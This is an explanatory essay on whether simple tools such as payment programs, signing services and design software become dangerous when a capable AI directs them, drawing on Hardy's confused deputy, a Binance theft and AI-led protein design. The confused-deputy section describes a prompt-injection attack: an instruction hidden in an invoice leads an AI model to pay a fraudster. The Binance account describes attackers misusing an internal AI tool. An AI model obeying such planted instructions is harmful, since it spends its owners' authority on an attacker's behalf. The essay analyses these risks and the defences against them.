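# Whether a simple tool can do serious harm when a more capable system directs it

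## The dispute and its terms

Many everyday machines and programs do one kind of thing. A thermostat turns heating on and off, a payment program sends money, and a valve controller opens and closes a valve. None of them understands what the heat or the money is for. For most of their history, people decided when these tools acted or set a fixed schedule for them. Since about 2023, companies have also connected artificial intelligence (AI) models to such tools so that the model issues the commands. People who think about the risks of AI disagree about what this changes. Many hold that a simple tool remains about as harmless as before, because it understands nothing and only carries out orders. Their opponents argue that a capable AI can supply the planning the tool lacks, and that the two together may act faster than anyone can intervene.

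### Why a simple tool seems safe

The strongest version of the reassuring view makes three claims. First, a simple tool can do only a fixed set of things. Nobody can make a thermostat send an email, so an engineer can list everything it might do and look for trouble before installing it. Second, a tool has no intentions. If someone uses it to do harm, the bad intention is that person's, and employers, courts and police have long experience with such people. Third, people can switch it off. A thermostat does not hide or copy itself to another building, so a fault lasts only until somebody notices and cuts the power. Someone who holds this view can accept that tools cause accidents, including fatal ones, and still think an AI using them creates no new danger.

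Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, put the point about intentions in print in 1960, in a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and had grown worried about where it led. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. His main example was IBM's checkers-playing program, which Samuel had written. The program reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

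Samuel answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, adding that it has no will (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He also wrote, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in the newsletter Pessimists Archive). He held that, apart from the occasional malfunction, any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from the programmer's by following the programmer's rules. To believe anything else, he argued, is to believe in magic or to think that the human will is an illusion.

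By using the word "subsidiary", Samuel concedes, perhaps more than he meant to, that a machine can arrive at intermediate aims nobody wrote down, so long as a person wrote the rules for arriving at them. This is a good account of where a machine's aims come from, but it leaves open whether the person can foresee the results. Samuel's own program is a difficult case for him, since every winning move followed from his rules and he could still lose to it. Wiener had already separated the two questions. He observed that people hear "nothing comes out that nobody put in" and take it to mean that they can interfere with the machine at any moment. The second claim needs its own defence, because people may be too slow to use the control they have.

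Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see that they were. The comments also quote Wiener's much calmer view from 1952, that machines had no independent will and that the danger in them was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". So in 1952 Wiener agreed with Samuel that machines had no will of their own, but still saw a modest danger in them.

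The best-known recent version compares AI to a toaster. In the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He described AI as mathematics and code, "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". Fortune (2023) highlighted the toaster line the day after the essay appeared.

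Andreessen's essay predicts that AI advisers will help chief executives, generals and heads of government make much better strategic decisions, and that AI will improve on nearly everything people now do with their own intelligence. His toaster comparison is therefore only about whether AI wants anything, not about how capable it is. Unlike a toaster, an AI that can help plan a military campaign has much of the ability needed to choose commands for another machine, and it can choose them well without wanting anything. The claim that AI is "controlled by people" is a separate claim, about ownership and supervision, and it does not follow from the absence of desires.

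Writers in the fall of 2026 put more weight on the people involved. That September a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it, along with OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and public alarm followed. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, replied that the thing to fear was some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, went further and wrote that everything people attribute to an AI "boils down at some level to human activity". He argued that the AI systems that had recently seemed to run wild were still under their handlers' control, but the handlers had stopped watching. He added that people can control these systems "if they bother to do so". That condition matters because inattentive operators are common, so even a reader who accepts all of Hiltzik's column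 has reason to worry about them.

The most careful statement of the view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It treats control as something people have to work at, and describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's work, and they expect organisations to be slow to trust AI where mistakes would be serious. In an earlier survey of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, they had found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. If organisations are this cautious everywhere, people will have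 years to build limits around each new use. But the evidence concerns high-stakes decisions, many of them in closely regulated fields, and an ordinary company that links an AI model to its accounts software may not think it is making a high-stakes decision.

### The terms, and a payment program

These writers use "tool" for a thermostat, a checkers program and the most advanced AI models alike, so they and their critics can easily misunderstand each other. This report uses narrower terms. A **tool** is a device or program that performs a fixed kind of action on command and sets no aims of its own. It is **narrow** if it can do only one kind of task, however well; a chess program that beats every grandmaster is still narrow. The **director** is the person or AI system that decides which commands a tool receives, in what order and when. The director and its tools together form the **directed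 system**. A tool's **authority** is everything it has both permission and the physical ability to change, such as accounts, files, valves or motors.

(The phrase "tool AI", which the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky brought into the debate in 2012, means something else: a powerful AI that reports its answers to people and leaves them to act.)

Suppose a company has a program that pays its bills. When given a command with an account number and an amount of $1,000 or less, the program sends the money. It can make up to 20 transfers a minute, and it does nothing without a command. It cannot read an invoice or tell whether a payee is a real supplier or a fraud. For years a clerk has typed the commands, and now the company proposes to let an AI model issue them. Other details, such as the company's account balance or a daily spending cap, can vary from case to case.

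The payment program is a narrow tool. Its director is now the clerk and may later be the AI model. Its authority over the company's money covers any transfer the bank's computers will accept. If the bank will send a transfer to anyone, a "suppliers only" rule in the staff handbook does not reduce that authority.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sorts AI systems into six levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, where the payment program belongs, a system can act only as dictated by its "principal", the party that directs it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the principal is usually a person or a group of people but can be another AI system. The program therefore stays at the lowest level when the AI model takes over from the clerk, and anyone who assesses the program alone will find no change.

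### Three meanings of "stupid"

Calling the payment program stupid might mean that it lacks understanding, generality, or power, which here means the ability to change things people care about. The program is stupid in the first two senses, since it does not understand what a transfer is for or what follows from one, and it can only send money. But it does have power, because running it moves money out of the account.

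The everyday argument uses "simple" in two senses. It moves from a true remark about understanding ("it's only a program, it has no idea what it's doing") to a conclusion about power ("so it can't do much harm"), and only the shared word connects them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an AI system along four separate dimensions: autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and efficacy, which is its ability to perceive its surroundings and affect them. They do not include understanding, and they say that a robot can find its way around a room without having beliefs about the room like a person's. They rate efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining how much a system can change with the kind of place in which it acts. A system that only observes rates 0 in any setting. One with a small set of actions rates 1 in a simulation but 3 in the physical world, the same as a system with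 a wider set of actions that can affect the world only through people who act on its output.

For example, one version of an AI financial adviser might recommend trades, while another carries out trades worth millions of dollars. Both could run on the same model with the same knowledge of markets, but the second has more authority to act.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the ratings rules of thumb, and the payment program is a case they fit only roughly. A bank transfer doesn't exactly fit any of their three kinds of place, because it is not a simulation, does not pass through a human intermediary, and moves no physical object. It is closest to the physical kind in the ways that matter for harm, because its effect lasts and nobody stands between the command and the result.

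| | Understanding | Generality | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment program | None | One task | Moves real money |
| Chess program on an unconnected computer | None outside chess | One task | None outside the game |
| AI model that only answers questions | Disputed | Wide | Only through people who act on its answers |
| AI model directing the payment program | Disputed | Wide | Moves real money |

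On their own, the AI model cannot move money and the payment program cannot choose a payee. Together they can do both, and no engineer had to improve either one.

### The opposing argument

The case against the reassuring view takes the directed system as the thing to assess. It has four premises:

1. What a tool can damage depends on its authority and not on its understanding.
2. A capable director supplies the planning the tool lacks.
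3. The two can act faster than people respond.
4. Neither the tool's limits nor other safeguards stop them first.

The conclusion is that a tool's lack of intelligence does not by itself make the directed system safe.

For the payment program, the first premise means that a transfer to a thief goes through as smoothly as one to the landlord. The second is about everything the program leaves to someone else: which accounts to pay, how much, in what order and at what hour. The third compares the speed of the transfers with the company's response time, which is the time its people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop it. The fourth covers the $1,000 limit, any automatic safeguard, such as a daily cap, and anyone whose job is to approve or watch the payments.

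The four premises don't require an AI with desires, because a director needs only to choose commands, whatever the source of its aims. They would be unaffected even if Samuel and Andreessen were entirely right about the will. The director could be a human thief, in which case the premises would describe an ordinary fraud. An AI director matters to the extent that it plans better or acts faster than the thief would. Hiltzik's point that people are behind everything an AI does mostly concerns blame. Even if a court traced every transfer back to the manager who connected the model to the program, the company would still have lost the money.

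The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. It is only that we can't infer that an arrangement is safe just because the tool is stupid. To support this, the premises need to be true together in only some realistic cases. The conclusion doesn't imply that directed systems are usually dangerous, or give any odds of disaster. A company that has put a low daily cap on its payment program may be perfectly safe, but because of the cap rather than the program's stupidity. If somebody raises the cap next year, the company will be less safe, even though the program will be just as stupid as before.

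The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. The closed list of actions is a serious reply to the fourth premise, and the off switch is a serious reply to the third. How well they work depends on what is on the list and how quickly someone can reach the switch. Narayanan and Kapoor could grant that the damage comes from authority and that AI can plan, and still expect institutions to keep the authority small and the safeguards good. They would then disagree with the opposing argument about how companies, banks and regulators behave, which people can check.

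## Whether a tool needs intelligence to do harm

The opposing argument starts from the premise that what a tool can damage depends on its authority, not its understanding. If so, a device should become more dangerous when someone connects it to more important things, even if it still works the same way.

The harm a household thermostat can do depends on what it controls. In a living room, its worst failure is a large heating bill or a burst pipe. If a clinic uses the same model to run its vaccine refrigerator, a wrong setting can spoil the whole stock.

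A chess program has far more skill than a thermostat, but on an unconnected computer it can only play chess. At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess program moved its pieces with a robot arm, which did not make it any better at chess. The arm gripped a seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation told the news agency TASS.

A gun senses and computes nothing, but one shot can kill. The payment program is not much more intelligent, and it can send away $20,000 a minute by making 20 transfers of $1,000. Fast trading software has lost its owners money far faster than that. The chess program is the most skilled of these three tools and the gun the least, but ranking them by the harm each can do in a minute would roughly reverse that order.

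Understanding still matters in two ways. First, people who understand an order can refuse it. A clerk might query a payment to an unknown account at three in the morning, but a payment program will send it, so using a tool that can't question its orders can remove a safeguard. Second, a capable system might use its intelligence to get more authority, by guessing a password or talking an employee into granting access. Understanding and authority are therefore not fully independent for a very capable AI, although they are for a thermostat or a payment program, which has only the authority that people gave it.

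### The confused deputy

Computer security has a name for a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The software architect Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), explained it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the 1970s. It went as follows:

1. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file, and the compiler would write extra information there to help find mistakes.
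2. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the compiler. It gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which held the statistics file.
3. The same directory held the billing records.
4. A customer with no right to change the billing file learned its name, and gave that name to the compiler as the place for the extra information.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

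The compiler is the deputy. It ran with both the customer's authority and Tymshare's, and it had no way to mark which one an action relied on. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm, but Tymshare would have lost its records either way.

The code that wrote the customer's file was originally correct. In Hardy's account, it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Someone who inspected only that code before and after would have found no difference, because what had changed was the compiler's authority.

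Hardy explained why making the compiler more discerning works badly. It could reject the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. It could reject the whole directory, but some people had good reason to write there. Hardy preferred to use "capabilities", which protect the bills without making the compiler any smarter. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Customers would hand over a token instead of a name, so a customer with no token for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

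Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related it to integrity, the property that untrusted input does not influence what should be trusted. An engineer can check for integrity by tracing who can influence which action, without assessing how intelligent the program is.

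AI models can be confused deputies too, and their greater understanding is only a partial defence. Suppose the company's AI model reads incoming invoices and directs the payment program. A fraudster can hide an instruction in an invoice, and if the model follows it, the fraudster is using the company's authority. Semgrep, which sells security software, predicted in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that AI agents would multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommended capabilities as the remedy.

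### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, helped by one of Binance's AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. In an initial report on November 3, Binance (2026) traced the attack to June.

That month an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets went looking for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After the interviews, they gave the engineer a coding exercise containing malicious code, which replaced a real development tool with a version that ran the attackers' commands, according to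 *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026).

On October 20, the attackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against Binance's wallet-signing service.

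The attackers moved the money through a narrow tool, the signing service, which supplies the cryptographic signature that a transfer needs before a blockchain, the shared record of who owns what, will accept it. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent the attackers 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The attackers also used the service to give their own program partial control over a Binance wallet on the Ethereum network. That control did not depend on Binance's normal withdrawal system, so it continued after Binance suspended withdrawals. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, almost four hours after the first, and Binance removed the attackers' program from the wallet at 00:10.

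Some coverage gave the AI a larger part than these events support. Landymore's headline blames "vibe coding", or having an AI write software from plain-language requests. But the coding tool's only role was that the first engineer was searching for it, and Binance caught that infection. Constantin's opening sentence states that the hackers used the internal AI tool to take over the wallets, but according to the chronology in the same article, they used it earlier, to get into two developers' systems. Binance's first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. The fuller report lists compromised AI tooling as one of five techniques.

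Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the hack was that the AI belonged to the victim. Segal said "none of it required a model" about the other steps, which relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad.

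The use of the AI tool, though new, may not have been decisive. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and had shown they would wait for months, so they might have reached the two developers some other way. If the AI tool had access that the engineer's computer lacked, it was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The signing service was not quite one, because the thieves used stolen credentials. But it is better evidence for the first premise, because it had authority over billions of dollars and the theft did not require it to understand anything.

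### A drug-design model with its aim reversed

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a narrow AI model that a small American company used to look for new medicines. The model proposed molecules and scored them, penalizing any it predicted to be poisonous. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might be misused. To prepare, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours, on the company's own server, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical weapons, but the researchers did not make any of the molecules.

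A small edit by the people directing the model was enough to switch it from medicines to poisons. The edit made it no more intelligent, and it had no concept of either. The researchers wrote that this possibility had not occurred to them in years of this work.

But the scores for the 40,000 designs were predictions, and nobody had tested them. Someone who wanted to use a design would still have to make the substance, keep it usable and deliver it, which takes skills and equipment that the model does not provide. The chemist Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery for *Science*, doubted that anyone intent on mass harm needed a new compound, since the known ones are already terrible enough. Urbina and colleagues accepted that a user would still need some expertise, but they thought models like theirs reduced the amount needed.

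The study therefore supports the first premise less directly than the Binance theft does. A signing service moves money as soon as it gets a command, whereas the drug-design model only produced a list, which could not hurt anyone until people with a laboratory acted on it. Some developers of biological design tools have added safeguards against this. The experiment still showed that a narrow tool can be as useful for a bad aim as for a good one, and that switching between them may take very little work.

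### Pitt and Latour on the gun

Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether harm like this comes from the tool or from the person, often using a gun as the example. Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014) defends the view that tools are neutral. He argues that values belong to people, who act on them when they decide what to make and how to use it. Many people with different aims contribute to any complicated object. Pitt thinks anyone who claims that the object itself contains a value should be able to say whose value it is and how we would find it there.

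In *On Technical Mediation*, Bruno Latour (1994) rejected both "guns kill people" and "people kill people". He argued that a person holding a gun is a new, composite actor, with abilities that neither the person nor the gun has alone. This actor may also have new aims, since someone who meant only to injure may decide to kill once they are holding a gun. Latour made the same point about bombers, which cannot fly without an air force.

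The two positions are easier to compare if we separate causing harm, enabling it and being to blame for it. At Tymshare, the compiler caused the loss by overwriting the file, and the company had enabled it by granting the permission. Only someone who knew, or should have known, what would happen can be to blame. The compiler therefore can't be blamed, but the customer can if the act was deliberate, and perhaps so can whoever granted the permission without checking what else was in the directory.

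Pitt's argument is about values, so it bears mainly on blame. A person can agree with all of it and still think that a gun enables killings that bare hands would not. Latour's idea of a composite mainly describes what people and tools can do together, and that part seems right. Latour also wanted to spread responsibility over the whole composite, which is harder to accept, because a gun cannot answer for anything or learn from punishment. The first premise is about what tools can cause and enable, so it doesn't depend on who wins this argument, and Pitt could accept it without giving up neutrality.

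### Taking the tool away

A counterfactual test gives a rough measure of how much harm a tool enables. The tool's contribution is the difference between the harm a director could do with it and the harm the same director could do without it.

Suppose a thief has the clerk's password and the company's account holds plenty of money. With the payment program, the thief can send out $1.2 million in an hour. Without it, the thief has to type each transfer into the bank's website. At one transfer every two minutes, with the same $1,000 limit, that comes to $30,000 in an hour, so the program adds $1.17 million to the theft. If the website let the thief send the whole balance in one transfer, the program would add nothing. The same tool can therefore add more or less harm, depending on what else its director can use.

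The legal scholar Franklin Zimring applied much the same reasoning to guns in *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), which compared gun and knife attacks in Chicago police records and found that the gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang had argued a decade earlier that taking away the gun would prevent few killings, because the killer would find another way. If Wolfgang was right, the gap partly reflects who chooses a gun. Zimring answered that most of the killings grew out of quarrels and looked much like the attacks that victims survived, which suggests that few of the attackers had decided to kill beforehand. Anyone applying the test to real cases faces the same difficulty, because people who pick the more powerful tool may also be more determined.

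People who assess AI risk call the same quantity "uplift". In a 2024 passage reproduced in *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence), by the research group AI Impacts, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that the few studies then available gave no clear evidence that AI models made biological pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. AI Impacts also lists the reply that an AI which speeds up dangerous technologies should speed up the defences against them. A full accounting of uplift would subtract that help, and Urbina's model is normally used to steer chemists away from poisons.

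| Tool removed | What the director could still do | What the tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | Nothing to the billing file | The whole loss |
| Binance's signing service | Hold employees' computers and credentials, but sign no transfers | Nearly the whole loss |
| Binance's internal AI tool | Look for another way into the two developers' systems | Uncertain, perhaps mostly time |
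| Urbina's drug-design model | Work from compounds that are already known | A list of untested candidates |

The two tools that added most to the harm had no intelligence, and both had direct control over what their owners lost.

However, the test does not divide responsibility for the harm. The thieves could not have taken the money the way they did without the signing service, and the service would have gone on signing ordinary withdrawals without the thieves. By this measure, each accounts for nearly all of the $6.34 billion, and there is no sensible way to split the sum between them.

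## What a more capable director adds to a simple tool

Binance's signing service could authorise transfers worth billions of dollars, but the thieves had to choose the wallet, the recipient and the timing. The second premise of the opposing argument is that a capable director supplies the planning a tool lacks, and that an AI model can be such a director.

Suppose the company asks its AI model to settle the month's bills. The model has to split that goal into steps: collect the invoices, match each one to an order, pay it and check the bank statement. It has to pick a tool for each step and put the steps in a sensible order, for example by matching each invoice before paying it. Then it has to read the results. If a transfer fails because the bank's computers are busy, the model can try again, but if the supplier has closed the account, it needs a new plan, such as asking the supplier for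 new details. The payment program does none of this, and if set to repeat, it would keep sending the same transfer to the closed account.

A director can also do much of this work in advance, for example by setting a heating timetable or writing a script of 500 transfers. The script can include some changes of plan, such as "if the bank rejects this account, use that one". A director that works in advance can be slow and expensive, and it need not be present when the tool acts. If an AI model has already handed over a harmful script, disconnecting the model will not help, so somebody has to stop the tool. But a script can handle only the problems its writer foresaw. A live director can respond to new ones, as long as it keeps its access and the results it reads are accurate. The Binance thieves used both methods, adapting for months to what they found and then running a script.

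### How noticing errors changes the odds

Long plans fail easily if nobody corrects mistakes. If a plan has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole plan has about an 8% chance of success (0.95^50).

Now suppose the director notices every error and can try each step up to three times. A step fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). The plan now finishes about 99% of the time, even though the tool's error rate per attempt hasn't changed.

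The result is much worse if some errors look like successes. Suppose the director misses one error in five, and any missed error ruins the plan. Each attempt then works 95% of the time, fails visibly 4% of the time and fails unnoticed 1% of the time. With unlimited retries, the visible failures stop mattering, and each step ends correctly 95 times out of 96. A 50-step plan therefore succeeds about 59% of the time. Going back to a limit of three tries would lower that figure by only 0.2 percentage points, because extra retries don't fix errors the director misses.

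In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p and a share u of the errors goes unnoticed, a plan of n steps finishes correctly with probability [p / (p + u(1 − p))]ⁿ. For 50 steps at 95%, with unlimited retries:

| Share of errors that go unnoticed | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 88% |
| 1 in 5 | 59% |
| 1 in 2 | 27% |
| All | 8% |

These figures assume that errors are independent, so one failure does not make the next more likely, and reversible, so each retry starts from the same place. Transfers involving the closed account are not independent, because the tenth fails for the same reason as the first. A payment to the wrong supplier may not be reversible, because the money has gone. Retrying can even cause the damage if a transfer goes through but the confirmation gets lost, because the second attempt pays the bill twice.

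The calculation also covers only plans in which every step has to work. A thief who sends 50 separate transfers of $1,000, each with a 95% chance of getting through, does not need every transfer to succeed and can expect to steal $47,500. The 8% figure therefore understates the risk from plans that can do a lot of harm without being completed.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the same problem for computer hardware. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), he described how to build a dependable machine from parts that fail at random. One of his methods was to run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote of their outputs, using a voting part that could also fail. If each copy errs 5% of the time and the voting part errs 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.7% of the time. The method fails if the voting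 part errs one time in six or more, and the machine's final output can't be more reliable than the last voting part.

Voting has an advantage over retrying because nobody has to recognise an error. The copies only have to make different mistakes, or make them at different times. But both methods depend on a checker, and in a directed system the director often does the checking. If the director misreads one result in a hundred, those misreadings limit how far repeating the work can lower the error rate.

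### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, advanced models working alone on the whole puzzle did well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. Other researchers had found that models could fail long tasks even when they had a correct plan to follow.

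Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. Each call received a written strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the position that would result. An ordinary program managed the process:

1. It discarded any reply that was badly formatted or that reached a limit of 750 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Such replies were more often wrong.
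2. It kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
3. It passed the winning position to the next call.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Voting on each move makes this less surprising. Without voting, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has effectively no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If an answer must lead by k votes to be accepted, the chance that a wrong answer wins a given move is about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single reply is right. For p = 0.999 and k = 3, that is about one in a billion, which gives the whole puzzle a 99.9% chance of success. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

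This again assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these shared errors.

People supplied all the direction in this experiment before the first move. They wrote the strategy into every request and fixed the voting procedure, so the small model never had to invent or change a plan. Using a more advanced model would have cost thousands of dollars more. The experiment is good evidence that a cheap and fairly limited tool can carry out a very long plan when someone else has done the planning and arranged the checks.

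However, the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The system could see the exact position at every point, and it voted on each move before making it, so it never had to undo anything. A company could likewise have its AI model vote on every transfer before sending it. But voting would not help much with a convincing fake invoice, because every call to the model might return the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights", such as thinking of a strategy, from "execution", and their main experiment tested only execution.

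### Language models in charge of protein software

Protein design is a better test of live direction because the designer has to choose an approach for each new problem. The field also has many narrow tools. One program may generate shapes for a protein, another may fill in the amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third may predict whether the result will bind to its target. These tools are far more sophisticated than a payment program, but someone still has to decide what to run them on.

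Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a group of language models in that position in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, published in *Nature*. One model acted as principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory, and led the others through research meetings. It also decided what expertise the group needed, according to Stanford (2025). A human researcher set the problem and gave general feedback. An earlier version of the paper, *The Virtual Lab* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reported that the human wrote about 1.3% of the project's text and the models wrote the rest.

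The task was to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The models chose a procedure that started from four known nanobodies and used three existing programs. According to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, ESM evaluated possible mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer modelled the structures of the mutated nanobodies, and Rosetta refined those structures. A weighted score then ranked the candidates, while another language model looked for mistakes. The group had its procedure and designs within a few days, according to *With no need for sleep or food*, an account from Biohub, the research institute whose scientists tested the designs.

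Two of the 92 nanobodies bound better to the newer JN.1 or KP.3 variants and still bound strongly to the original virus's spike protein. That is a modest yield, and the models started from working nanobodies. Even so, Swanson and colleagues showed that language models can pick suitable narrow programs and connect them into a working procedure with little human help.

A larger test followed in August 2026. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two AI models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, 16 target proteins and had them design new small proteins that would bind to the targets. A model had either 48 hours and $50,000 of computing for 14 targets at once, or 24 hours and $10,000 for a single target. It researched each target, chose a site on the target's surface, installed open-source design programs and decided how to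 combine them. It then improved the promising candidates and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. On the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Of the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% bound.

People supplied some of this direction in advance, in a protocol of about 16,000 words that set out the general method, and Claude made the particular choices as it worked. Roughly a third of the protocol covered the science, including a rule that Claude had to try at least seven shape-generating programs on every target. The rest covered practical management, such as pacing the budget, delegating work to other copies of the model and checking results before reporting them. The researchers revised the management instructions over several trial campaigns until Claude could reliably keep going for a day or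 two.

It is harder to measure how much those choices added, because nobody ran the same programs with a weaker director or with human experts on the same budget. The nearest comparison is with open competitions on six of the targets, where teams of varying expertise submitted designs. Claude had a higher success rate on four of the six and about the same rate on the other two. On a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound (23 under the competition's own counting rule), compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. But Claude's reading list included results from four of these competitions, and the budgets differed, so better direction probably explains only part of the gap. More time and money also helped. On the same 13 targets, Mythos Preview produced 143 binders when it worked on one target at a time and 104 when it handled them all together, but the first arrangement also gave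 it 2.8 times as much computing per target.

One limit on Claude's contribution was that its ranking of its designs predicted binding only about as well as the programs' own scores did. When those scores were misleading, Claude had little other evidence to use. None of its 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound, yet their typical score was almost as high as for VEGF-A, a target on which 54 of 90 succeeded. In the 50-step calculation, these failures would count as unnoticed errors. The laboratory results arrived only after Claude had finished, so it could not use them to change its approach.

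In November 2026, OpenAI tested having the general-purpose model do some of the specialised work itself. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind five targets in the first laboratory experiment. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success on every target. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised shape-designing program, had reported 19%. A second experiment redesigned the binding loops of existing nanobodies, and 128 of 182 new versions worked.

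The 10.9% is therefore a score for the combination, not for GPT-6.2 alone. Claude reached 27% by directing specialised programs throughout, although the targets and tests differed too much for a firm comparison. For now, a director may do better by using a good narrow tool than by attempting the same job itself. That could change soon, since OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer-scored test of shape design.

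### Can one bad step spoil the plan?

A sceptic could reply to all of these experiments that a system is only as reliable as its weakest part. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea, in which one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Meyerson and colleagues considered the same objection to their own method, which divides a puzzle into a million calls, each of which could fail.

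Whether a director can overcome a weak step depends on why it is weak. If a tool works only one time in ten, but its failures are visible and harmless, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Claude's work on TNFα, an inflammation protein against which several earlier design efforts had reported no success, roughly followed this pattern. It had 150 designs tested, built on 92 different shapes. Twelve bound, and those used only four of the shapes. A director may also avoid the weak step by using another tool or another route to the same goal. Defenders should therefore be wary of relying on one difficult step unless every route goes through it.

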